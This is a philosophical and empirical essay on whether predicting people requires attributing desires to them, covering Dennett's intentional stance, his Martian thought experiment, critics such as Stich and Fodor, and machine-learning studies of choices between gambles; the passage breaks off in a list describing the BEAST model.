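# Does predicting people require attributing desires to them, and how deep must those desires go?

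## The argument and its terms

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by crediting them with beliefs and desires. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett treated this practice as a predictive strategy that works on people, animals and some machines. Philosophers still disagree about whether predicting people requires it. If it does, a further question is how deep the desires must go. The predictor might need to know only what someone wants this minute, or what they have wanted for years, or what they think is worth wanting.

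Suppose Anna comes home from work and finds a plate of biscuits on the kitchen table, and her flatmate expects her to take one. He attributes beliefs to her, for instance that these are biscuits and that nobody is saving them for a guest. He also attributes to her a desire to eat one, because someone with the same beliefs and no appetite would walk past the table.

Beliefs and desires yield a prediction only together, which makes it hard to find evidence for either. Dennett gives the example of a man standing under a tree. We can infer that he believes it is raining if we assume he wants to stay dry, or that he wants to stay dry if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett responds by assuming that people are mostly rational, so that they have most of the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. When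 a prediction fails, people first suppose that the man did not hear, did not know, or cared more about something else, and they give up the assumption that he is rational last.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett introduced his terms by considering how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. The player could take the *physical stance*, which means starting from the machine's physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. The physical stance is more useful for predicting breakdowns, since anyone can predict that a flooded computer will not play.

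A player who takes the *design stance* learns the program, follows its instructions by hand, and assumes that every part works, ignoring what the machine is made of. People predict alarm clocks this way without knowing whether there is a spring or a battery inside. The method fails when a part malfunctions or the design is too complicated to follow. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even the people who wrote them to follow.

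That leaves the *intentional stance*. The player asks what the best move would be, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the computer has, and then expects that move. The information may include facts about the player, such as an inability to see four moves ahead or a fondness for trading knights for bishops. These predictions are risky, because they fail if the program is poor or the player is not good enough to find the best move. Even so, Dennett (1991) estimates in *Real Patterns* that the stance can usually eliminate ninety percent of the legal moves.

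Calling the computer's information its beliefs and its goals its desires is a small step from here, and Dennett did not mind whether anyone took it. A player who prefers to speak of an information store and goal specifications does the same calculation and gets the same prediction. So a predictor can ascribe a desire without supposing that the computer feels anything, and a line of code that assigns the computer a goal would count. The choice of stance is also practical and can change with the job. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

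### The argument, and a gap in it

For people, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, spelled the method out. Treat the person as a rational agent. Work out what they ought to believe, given what they have been in a position to learn. Work out what they ought to want, beginning with the things nearly everyone wants, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain. Then predict that they will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true. The case for using it on people comes down to this:

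1. People are too complex for anyone to predict from their physics or their design.
2. Ascribing beliefs and desires to people predicts much of what they do, and does so cheaply.
3. So an efficient predictor of people will ascribe desires to them.

A thrown brick illustrates the claim about complexity. Anyone can predict that the person it is thrown at will duck, but Dennett held in *Real Patterns* that this prediction would always be intractable for someone who had to trace the photons from the brick to the eye and the neurotransmitters from there to the muscles.

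The same paper illustrates more exactly how attributing desires saves computation. Dennett imagines a chess computer made entirely of cells on an enormous grid, each switching on or off according to one simple rule. An observer who knows the rule can predict the grid perfectly, but must compute a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who recognises a chess player can work out White's likely move in their head. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests why attributing desires also saves work with living creatures. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. These episodes probably share no physiological feature that other behaviour lacks, but the desire for food accounts for all of them.

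The intentional stance saves calculation but is less accurate. Dennett concedes that it is bad at predicting exactly what a stock trader will buy or which words a politician will use, though it does well at coarser forecasts, such as that the politician will side with the unions against the party. He also allows that a simple pattern with many exceptions and a complicated one with few can both be worth relying on. Which is more efficient depends on how much harm errors do and how much calculation the predictor can manage, so the answer may differ for a flatmate and a data centre.

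A larger gap is that the conclusion follows only if physics, design and desire are the only routes to a prediction, or at least the best ones. Suppose the flatmate had a record of what Anna did on the last thousand evenings when there were biscuits on the table. He could forecast her behaviour from the frequencies. This method uses no physics and attributes no desire to her, and it is not obviously a theory of her design. Dennett allowed for such methods when he wrote that there "may someday be other strategies" for predicting behaviour.

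### Necessary, most efficient, or merely useful

How much such a rival weakens the argument depends on how strongly one reads the conclusion. On the strongest reading, ascribing desires is *necessary*, meaning nobody can predict people well without it. On a weaker reading, it is the *most efficient* method, and others take more effort or predict less accurately. On the weakest, it is *merely useful*, one good method among several.

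Dennett's own wording varies between these. He writes that the intentional strategy is often the only practical one for people, animals and computers, and that it gives predictive power "we can get by no other method", which is close to a claim of necessity. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, gives the efficiency version, that no other stance would work so well, and adds that sceptics deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes the stance as a heuristic for quick and dirty predictions, which means that it need only be useful.

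Hardly anyone would dispute that attributing desires to people is useful. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that economists, political scientists, anthropologists and historians all take the intentional stance towards the people they study. Without it, he argues, they would have to explain human action the way physicists explain the diffusion of heat. His argument is strong for explanation but weaker for prediction, since forecasts can come true without an intelligible account of why people act.

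The best argument that predicting people requires attributing desires to them is Dennett's reply to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour from stimuli and responses without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett imagines strapping a mathematician into a box so that only his head can move. The man is shown the problem seven times five on a card and has two buttons within reach, labelled 35 and 34. After a few electric shocks, a voice orders him to answer. Dennett predicts that he will press 35 with his forehead, without any training. Dennett reaches this prediction by crediting the man with arithmetic and a wish to give the right answer, even though the prediction itself can be stated entirely in terms of sounds, marks and head movements.

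In a second example, a mouse learns to take four steps forward and press a bar for food. Then someone moves the bar an inch further away. Everyone expects the mouse to take a fifth step, because they think it wants the food. If it had learned only a sequence of bodily movements, it would stop after four steps and miss the bar.

This counts against Skinner's description of his own results. It also suggests that a good way to test any predictor is to change the situation and see whether its predictions stay accurate. But I do not think it shows that predicting people requires attributing desires to them.

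A predictor that had watched many mice, with the bar in many positions, might learn to expect the fifth step without a concept of food. One could answer that such a predictor has learned to represent the desire without labeling it as one. The dispute would then be about what counts as attributing a desire.

### How deep a desire goes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This definition covers both cravings and lifelong ambitions. The example of Anna and the biscuits can illustrate three depths of desire.

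A *momentary want* is a desire for something here and now. Anna sees the plate and wants a biscuit. The want may be gone in ten minutes, so it helps predict what she will do for roughly that long.

A *stable preference* persists across months and situations, whether or not the person has ever thought about it. Anna likes ginger biscuits better than plain ones. She buys them for home and picks them out of the tin at her mother's, and she might be surprised to have this pointed out. Her flatmate can use the preference to predict what she will buy next month, even when there are no biscuits in sight. The encyclopedia draws a related distinction between Nora, whose desire for tea is affecting her right now, and Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months but seldom thinks about them. Like Ben's desire, a stable preference usually continues to exist while it has no effect.

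A *reflective value* is something a person endorses wanting after thinking it over. Anna has thought about her health and concluded that she wants to be someone who eats little sugar. She may hold this value even while she wants a biscuit and is reaching for the plate. Reflective values often involve second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as a wish not to crave biscuits.

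Momentary desires, lasting desires and reflective values can conflict on the same evening, and a predictor that uses only one of them will sometimes be wrong. Dennett's examples do not involve reflective values. He predicts that a mouse with a cat to its left and cheese to its right will go right, and he places its desire for that cheese under more general desires to eat and to avoid peril. Those general desires are lasting, so even this simple case involves more than momentary desire. But the mouse does not need to approve of what it wants for the prediction to work, and the chess computer does not need to approve of winning. His argument could therefore succeed completely and still leave open whether predicting people ever requires attributing reflective values to them.

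### Wants as numbers

Economists and AI researchers often represent desires with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use one to turn Dennett's idea into a measurement. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They then ask how much better one can predict the mouse by assuming that it pursues this utility, with some adjustable amount of error, than by tossing a coin.

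Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best version of the hypothesis gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Its accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each move the mouse made, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The coin's accuracy is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to cheese. This measure is zero for a mouse that moves at random and 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, for one that always goes to the cheese.

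The number measures little beyond predictive gain. MacDermott and colleagues note that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The number also doesn't measure how deep a desire goes, since +1 for cheese fits a passing craving as well as a settled taste. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity. Dennett would accept part of this. He held that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it predicts is a perfectly objective fact.

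A utility function that fits someone's choices need not represent their actual desires, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that the best explanation of the fit is usually that it does. Whether the function describes desires depends largely on what one means by a preference. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry contrasts a view popular among economists, that preferences merely represent choices, with the view that they are mental attitudes, typically a person's considered judgments about which option is better. If Anna's flatmate gives ginger biscuits a higher number than plain ones, he is only summarising her shopping on the first view, but on the second he is saying something about her mind, and perhaps about something close to a reflective value.

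### Knowing a value without sharing it

The question has practical importance for AI researchers. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and much of that text records what people do and say. If prediction alone teaches values, such a program could know what people value without being motivated by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens beliefs to declarative sentences, which are meant to match the world, and desires to imperatives, which call for the world to change. Knowledge of someone else's desire is a belief in this sense, as when Dennett's chess player credits the computer with the goal of winning in order to stop it from winning. Some people make the stronger claim that any good enough predictor must contain human values, but that needs a separate argument.

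Any successful prediction of a person raises three questions. The first is whether the predictor forecast a single act, an average over many people, or a course of conduct over months. The second is what the predictor had to attribute to the person to make the forecast. A desire counts here only if attributing it improves the forecast. In Dennett's example, we could predict that a lectern will stay put by attributing to it a desire to remain at the centre of the civilised world, but we already knew it would stay put. The third question is how deep the attribution went, whether to a momentary want, a stable preference or a reflective value.

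## Dennett's Martian and the telephone call about dinner

In *True Believers*, Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to someone. He then defends the method against an imaginary rival, a Martian who predicts people from physics alone. If the Martian can do this, predicting people does not strictly require attributing desires to them, so Dennett has to explain what the Martian is missing.

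### Which desires to attribute

The predictor starts from the desires that a person ought to have. Dennett's list includes survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. These desires are basic in that they usually end "why" questions. If Anna takes a coat because she wants to be comfortable, nobody asks what she wants comfort for.

The predictor works out other desires from these. People want what they believe is good for them and what they believe is the best means to something else they want. If Anna wants to be comfortable and believes the boiler is broken, her flatmate can attribute to her a desire for a plumber. Dennett allows for strange or harmful desires, but a predictor who attributes one needs a special story about how the person came to have it.

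A predictor also needs some idea of what people care about in order to work out what they believe. Dennett's rule is to attribute to someone the truths that their experience has made available and that are relevant to their interests. He does not usually know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, although he could easily count them, because he does not care. But in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written about an earlier version of the paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy guessed that one could often attribute beliefs without attributing goals.

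These rules might lead a waiter to expect that a customer wants lunch, but never that the customer wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. The waiter learns this because the customer tells him. Dennett doubts that a creature without language could even have such a specific desire.

Speech can also make a desire look more exact than it was. People often have to say what they want in order to get it, and what they say is often narrower than what would have satisfied them. Dennett jokes about a customer who asks for baked beans and whose waiter replies, "How many?" If the customer names a number and is a man of his word, he then has an interest in getting exactly that many. An order is therefore excellent evidence of what a customer will accept in the next half hour, weaker evidence of what he wanted before he opened the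 menu, and still weaker evidence of whether he likes omelettes in general or approves of drinking at lunch.

Dennett shows how far the method reaches by imagining that the US Secretary of State announces he is a paid agent of the KGB. We can predict dozens of consequences. The President would confer with the Cabinet and suspend the Secretary pending an investigation. Reporters would write about the news conference, editors would comment on the reports, and readers would write letters to the editors. Nobody has seen such an announcement, so this example is harder than Anna's biscuits for a predictor who relies on past frequencies. They would have to use what presidents and newspapers did in other scandals, which might be enough to predict many of these consequences.

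### A Martian who needs only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested the Martians as an objection. They are so intelligent that people are as simple to them as a thermostat is to an engineer. They see subatomic particles where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, and they can calculate the closing Dow Jones average days in advance. They predict what each individual will do without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone.

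Nozick objected that people might then have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers with limited minds. Dennett grants that the Martians might be able to predict the future of the whole human race, but replies that they would still miss something objective.

In Dennett's first example, the Martians watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the market would have responded the same way if he had moved his fingers differently or used other words, or if another broker had placed the order. Dennett argues that Martians who do not see this miss a real pattern.

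They might not make any wrong predictions as a result. Beings who can calculate what the market will do after this call can also calculate what it would do if the broker had a cold or dialled with his left hand, and they would get the same answer each time. But they would lack a short account of why the answers agree, which is a failure of understanding and means they would do far more calculation than they need to.

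Bennett's example has more to do with prediction. If we know that an animal wants food, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit *somehow*, without knowing which way the rabbit will run. A Martian could reach this conclusion only by calculating many possible chases and noticing that the animal pursues the rabbit in all of them. Attributing the desire is most useful to a predictor who does not know the details, and human predictors almost never know them.

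### The contest over dinner

Dennett's best-known example in the paper is a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets the caller as "dear" and asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. Then she tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully.

The Earthling predicts that a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one holding a paper bag with a bottle of alcohol in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate a huge number of interactions to reach it, such as the car slowing down at an intersection five miles away to avoid hitting another vehicle. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection, so his success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how he could know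 that the person who got out to buy the bottle would get back into the car.

Both predictions come true, so the contest does not show that physics fails, but the Martian still has to explain how the Earthling predicted correctly from so little information. When Dennett gave the paper in Oxford, someone in the audience pointed out that the Martian could have predicted the Earthling's prediction too, since the Earthling is also made of particles. Dennett agreed, but replied that the Earthling's words would then appear as if on a Ouija board, and the Martian would still be baffled that they turned out to be true.

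McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, argue that this bafflement has no special connection with desires. In a section called *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, they imagine the Earthling watching a rock roll down a rugged slope. He sees nothing that could stop it and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian calculates every bounce and is just as amazed that the Earthling was right. But the Earthling has worked out where the rock will end up and inferred what it must pass on the way, without attributing a desire to it.

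McGregor and Chrisley conclude that Dennett made the contest unfair by letting the Martian reason only forwards, from causes to effects. If the Martian could also reason backwards, from a likely outcome to the steps leading to it, the rock would no longer seem miraculous. The Martian could learn to do this without the concept of a desire.

I think this weakens Dennett's example but does not defeat it. The Earthling expects the rock to reach the bottom because he can see the slope, but he can see nothing in the kitchen that would bring a car to Mrs Gardner's drive. He expects the car because he thinks the caller wants to come home. If the Martian also had to rely on the sound of the telephone call, it could infer almost nothing from physics about a car miles away. The Earthling would then predict the car's arrival more reliably than the Martian, as well as more economically.

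However, the contest only compares the Earthling with a Martian who predicts from physics. A third contestant, with recordings of ten thousand similar calls and notes on what happened after each one, could learn that these words are usually followed by a car and a bottle. We can't determine from Dennett's contest whether the Earthling would beat this contestant. That requires experiments, such as those on how people choose between gambles.

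Dennett also argues that the Martians could not entirely do without the concept of desire. A Martian who enters a prediction contest already treats its opponent as having beliefs and wanting to win. More generally, Dennett thinks that beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs and desires, and must see others that way too if they intend to learn what the others know.

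Even if that is right, the Martians may not need the concept to predict *us*. Dennett allows that they might see themselves as having beliefs and desires without recognising that people have them too. His argument also applies only to intelligent beings, so it does not cover a printed table of what callers did after similar conversations, which could be used to forecast the dinner even though it has no view of itself.

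### When a description is worth having

The advantage that remains after these objections is mostly economy. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett explains how to measure it. He describes a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, so the picture looks like a series of black bars. Random printing errors have made a few dots the wrong colour.

Suppose you want to send this picture to a friend. You could list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, since a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Or you could send the rule for making the bars and a list of the exceptions. Say that the rule takes 100 bits and that nine dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the dots, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The message is then:

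100 bits for the rule + 9 × 10 bits for the exceptions = 190 bits

This reproduces the picture exactly and is much shorter than 900 bits. If ninety dots were wrong, listing them would take 900 bits by itself, so this method would save nothing. A more efficient code could still save some space, but if each dot had an even chance of being wrong, no code could use the bars to save anything.

Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found it. The description can contain errors, as long as correcting them takes less space than the rule saves. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, restates the idea as a sum:

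total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections

A longer rule can therefore be better if it makes fewer mistakes. Gładziejewski compares two rules for a string of sixteen digits. One is two digits long and makes ten mistakes, for a total of 12. The other is eight digits long but makes two mistakes, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16 digits. He counts each mistake as one bit, which keeps the sums simple but leaves out the bits needed to record where the mistakes are.

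In practice, people often do not bother with the corrections. The Earthling can say in one sentence that the caller wants to bring his boss home for dinner, with wine. That is enough to predict the drive, the stop at the shop and the return to the car, but not the brand of wine or the exact route. The Martian can predict those details too, with an enormous amount of calculation.

The criterion does not require the short description to mention desires, though. A rule about habits or the time of day would also meet it if the rule were short and accurate enough. Gładziejewski's examples of compression include a large language model, whose parameters are a heavily compressed version of the text it learned from, and nobody wrote those parameters as a list of beliefs and desires. Dennett shows that attributing desires is far simpler than tracking particles, but almost any workable method would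 be simpler than that.

### People who want what is bad for them

Another objection is that Dennett's rules describe someone more rational than most people. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011; first published in 1981) gives examples of people who do not want what they ought to want. A successful writer with good health and many friends wants to die, and kills himself. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives stares at a bar by the checkout for a minute, then buys it and eats it. A spider collector who dislikes hot weather spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a new specimen.

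Stich considers the writer and the chocolate eater irrational. The collector seems sane, but it would be odd to say that he *ought* to want a spider. A predictor that attributed only the desires people ought to have would attribute none of these desires.

People also make mistakes in reasoning. Dennett claims that we doubt someone's rationality last. Stich objects with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich first supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

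Dennett has a reasonable answer to this. In a passage that Stich quotes, he accepts that people correct their predictions using what they have learned from experience about others' beliefs and desires, but he insists that these corrections are added to a basic framework of rationality. Stich prefers this version of the view but sees no need for the framework. On his account, we compare other people with ourselves. We can make sense of the boy's mistake because we make similar ones, and someone whose reasoning is nothing like ours is much harder to understand.

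Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, argue that many predictions do not depend on rationality. Some chess players reliably fall for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. An opponent can exploit this without knowing what is wrong with the players' planning. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* contains a similar point about alarm clocks. If you notice that a clock runs slow, you can predict when it will ring without knowing what is inside it. McCarthy thought that human malfunctions were often predictable too.

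Fodor and Lepore's other example is a newsboy. They expect him to deliver tomorrow's paper because he intends to, and people generally do what they intend. They have never asked about his motives. If they wondered, they would assume he had some sensible reason, but their prediction does not depend on whether he does it for money, to please his parents or because he believes in a free press. They still attribute something like a desire to him, since they assume he intends to deliver the paper.

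A predictor could also keep assuming that someone is rational by inventing beliefs for them. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that this is always possible. Whatever an agent does, one can attribute to it the belief that it must act in exactly that way or fail to achieve its goal. For instance, the man at the checkout might believe that something terrible will happen unless he eats the chocolate. The paper adds that such attributions will rarely be useful. As with the lectern's desire to stay where it is, one has to know the behaviour already to choose the belief.

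### When there is no fact about what someone wants

When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett's method gives no clear answer about what they believe or want. Dennett thinks there is no fact of the matter about exactly which desires they have, so the method isn't failing to detect them. He compares specifying these desires to drawing the wiring diagram of an amplifier that has partly melted.

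This is plausible for self-deception, but it does not help much with the man who eats the chocolate. He fairly obviously wants both to eat it and to avoid a week of hives. Dennett's rules allow for both desires, but they do not settle which one he will act on. If we assume that he is rational, we will predict that he walks away. Someone who knows how badly he craves chocolate might correctly predict that he will eat it, even though he would probably say afterwards that he should not have. His momentary want is a better guide to his behaviour here than anything he would endorse on reflection.

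If there is sometimes no fact about what a person wants, two predictors could attribute different desires to them and neither would be wrong. In *True Believers*, Dennett calls this possibility "practically negligible" for human beings, and he uses a thermostat to explain why. We might say that it wants the room to be warmer, but the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its desire is about heat. If it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would be much harder to interpret it as doing anything other than heating a room. People have far more connections to the world than this, so Dennett thinks that in practice only one interpretation will fit.

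Dennett was less reassuring ten years later, in *Real Patterns*. He imagines two people who interpret a woman called Ella slightly differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run and dismiss their occasional mistakes as noise. One predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and the other disagrees. Dennett argues that even if she does kill herself, this need not show that the first interpretation was better overall, because the first interpreter may have been wrong on other occasions, such as when Ella chose between steak and lobster.

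The two papers are consistent if such disagreements are possible but rare. But Ella's case shows that a rare disagreement can be about something extremely important. A mathematical proof also shows that rival interpretations of a person's behaviour always exist, so Dennett needs to show that they seldom matter.

### What the Earthling had to know

Dennett does not list the desires the Earthling needed to attribute in order to predict the dinner, but his rules suggest the following.

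| What the Earthling expects | Desire that would explain it | How deep it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The caller drives home within the hour | To be home for dinner this evening | Momentary want |
| The boss comes with him | To eat and have company | Basic desires for food and entertainment |
| The caller stops at a shop | To get the wine Mrs Gardner asked for | Momentary want |
| He gets back into the car | To be home for dinner this evening | Momentary want |
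| He avoids a collision on the way | To stay alive and unhurt | Basic desires for survival and absence of pain |

The basic desires count as stable preferences. The others come from the telephone call and will be gone by the end of the evening.

The Earthling could probably make his prediction with less than this. He does not know why the boss accepted the invitation, and does not need to. As with the newsboy, it may be enough to assume that the caller and his boss intend to come to dinner and that people usually do what they intend.

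None of the desires in the table is a reflective value. The caller may well have such values. He might think it important to be generous to guests or honest in shops. But the Earthling would make the same prediction whether the caller bought the wine out of love, out of habit or to avoid an argument, and whether he paid for it because he is honest or because he was afraid of being caught.

The most plausible exception is that the caller believes in keeping his word, since the prediction assumes that he will do what he agreed to do. Even here, the Earthling only needs to assume that people in the caller's position usually turn up. The caller's values would matter more if something tempted him to change his plans, such as his boss suggesting that they stop at a bar on the way. He would be more likely to refuse if he thought he owed it to Mrs Gardner to be on time than if he were going home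 only because he was hungry. The Earthling would then have a reason to find out what the caller thinks he owes her, but could not learn this from a short telephone call about wine.

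## Predicting choices between gambles with and without a theory of wants

Dennett's contest over dinner did not include a predictor with thousands of records but no account of what anyone wanted. Psychologists have since built such predictors and compared them with theories of desire, mostly on choices between gambles. Each option is a short list of payoffs and probabilities, so a theorist and a statistical program can start from the same numbers.

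### One choice, two explanations

Suppose Anna can have 3 points for certain, or a lottery ticket that pays 4 points with a probability of 80 percent and otherwise nothing. The points become money at the end of the experiment. The ticket's *expected value*, which is its average payoff over many draws, is:

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 points

Someone who cared only about the average would take the ticket. Many people take the 3 points.

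*Expected utility* theory can explain this by assuming that each extra point matters a little less to Anna than the one before. Say that the utility of a payoff is its square root. The ticket is then worth 0.8 × √4 = 1.6, and the certain 3 points are worth √3, or about 1.73, so she takes the points. People do not all choose alike, so a model that forecasts a group turns the difference in utility into a probability:

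probability of taking the 3 points = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × difference))

The number η sets how reliably people choose the option with more utility. If η is 0, they choose at random. If it is 5, the utility difference of 0.13 means about 66 percent of people will take the 3 points.

*Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, adds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. If Anna treats 80 percent as 70, the ticket is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points to her, so she will take the 3 points even if she wants every point equally. Her choice might therefore reflect how much she wants the points or how she handles probabilities, and we would need to see her choose among many different gambles to tell which.

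### Removing assumptions one at a time

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as in any earlier dataset. They paid each participant according to one decision picked at random.

Earlier theorists had written formulas for the utility curve by hand. Peterson and colleagues instead trained a series of neural networks, programs that adjust many internal numbers until their outputs fit the data. Each network had fewer built-in assumptions than the one before.

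The first network could learn only the shape of the utility curve, and the rest of the calculation was the same as Anna's. The learned curve looked much like the ones theorists had proposed. It flattened as payoffs grew and had a different shape for losses than for gains. The second network, a learned version of prospect theory, dropped the assumption that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities.

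A third network dropped the rule that a gamble's value is a sum of utilities multiplied by probabilities. It could combine a gamble's numbers in any way, as long as the value it gave one gamble didn't depend on the other. This improved predictions more than the move from expected utility to prospect theory had. The last network dropped that restriction too. It took in all the numbers for both gambles and produced a probability, with no utility function in its design. This step brought the largest improvement.

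Peterson and colleagues then built a *mixture of theories*. It has two utility curves, one of which weights losses more heavily than gains, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small chances. A network takes both gambles as input and determines how to blend the curves. The table shows the share of problems outside each model's training data on which the model predicted the gamble that most people chose.

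| Model | What the designers assumed about people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expected utility | One utility curve, with probabilities at face value | 81.41% |
| Learned prospect theory | One utility curve and one curve for probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, blended to suit the problem | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Nothing about how people value gambles | 84.81% |

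The unconstrained network gets about 34 more problems right in every thousand than expected utility does. Guessing would get half the problems right, so expected utility, the oldest theory in the table, achieves about nine tenths of the network's improvement over guessing by attributing one simple desire to everybody. This measure slightly overstates how well the theory does, because it treats a forecast of 55 percent for the popular gamble the same as a forecast of 95 percent.

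### When the other option changes what a payoff is worth

The first three models give a gamble the same value whatever else is on offer. The success of the fourth suggests that a gamble's value depends on the alternative. To find out what mattered about the other gamble, Peterson and colleagues let the utility of each payoff depend on different parts of the problem. Predictions barely improved when a payoff's utility depended on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but improved markedly when it also depended on the payoffs in the other gamble.

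This counts against explaining the choices by one fixed set of wants. If a number represents how much Anna likes ginger biscuits, that number should not change because someone puts shortbread on the other plate. Fixed numbers also rule out circular preferences, such as choosing ginger over plain, plain over shortbread, and shortbread over ginger. Unlike the first three models, the unconstrained network can predict such circular choices.

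But other things besides people's wants may change from one problem to the next. Some of the largest differences between expected utility and the unconstrained network came from problems in which every payoff of one gamble was better than every payoff of the other. Hardly anyone who is paying attention gets these wrong. Peterson and colleagues' version of expected utility uses the same η for easy and hard problems, so it can mispredict choices in an easy problem even if it is right about what people want.

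Some participants may not have been paying attention. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared these choices, made by online workers, with choices made in laboratory studies. When one gamble was plainly better in the statistical sense, the share of people who chose it was usually between 84 and 100 percent in the laboratory and between 62 and 97 percent online. A network trained on laboratory data predicted the online choices badly. Thomas and colleagues closed more than half of the gap between that network and one trained on the online data by assuming that about 28 percent of the online workers were guessing and the rest chose a little more erratically than people in the laboratory. A network that fits online choices very well has therefore partly learned how often online workers guess.

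In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) recorded 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games. Each player had two options, and the payoffs depended on both players' choices. The researchers scored each theory by its improvement over random guessing, as a percentage of the improvement an unconstrained neural network achieved. The Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the other's, scored 22 percent. A model of players who think one step ahead, make mistakes and dislike risk scored 82 percent.

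Zhu and colleagues then let a network adjust that kind of model to each game. When the network could vary how reliably players chose their best option and how error-prone they thought their opponents were, the score rose to 96 percent. Letting it also vary the depth of players' reasoning raised the score to 97 percent. The curve for how much players valued money stayed the same in every game. So in these games, differences in difficulty can explain nearly everything that the network predicted and the fixed theory missed, without any change in what people wanted. In a second experiment, people took longer and felt less sure in games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index, though the correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24.

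The gambles probably involve both kinds of change. Peterson and colleagues found that the most important effect of context in their mixture was on the choice of utility curve, which suggests that people value the same payoff differently beside different alternatives. But differences in difficulty can also change the fitted utility curve. In the formula for Anna's choice, halving every utility has the same effect as halving η, so a confusing problem may appear in a model as a weaker desire.

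### What a theory supplies when data are scarce

When the models are trained on only a few hundred problems, the ranking in the table reverses. A pair of gambles can take dozens of numbers to describe, and an unconstrained network must learn from examples even that people like a gamble better when its prizes go up. With few examples, it also fits noise in the data and carries those errors over to new problems. Expected utility has only a curve to fit, so its predictions may be slightly wrong everywhere but cannot be wildly wrong.

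*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that tested this. Entrants received people's choices on 210 problems and had to predict choices on 60 new ones. Only one of the twenty submitted models used no theory of behaviour, and it came sixteenth. The organisers scored each model by the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the model did. The winner, which combined theory with machine learning, scored about 24. The runner-up, which used no machine learning, scored nearly 23, and the model without theory scored about 15.

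The theory that did so well was not prospect theory. Both the winner and the runner-up relied on BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which has no utility curve. As *How Many Mechanisms* (2026) explains it, BEAST adds a gamble's expected value to the average of a few imagined outcomes, plus some random noise. The imagined outcomes reflect four tendencies, which apply to Anna's ticket as follows:

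- To avoid immediate regret, she should take the ticket, since it beats 3 points four times out of five.
- To get the best worst case, she should take the 3 points, since the ticket might pay nothing.
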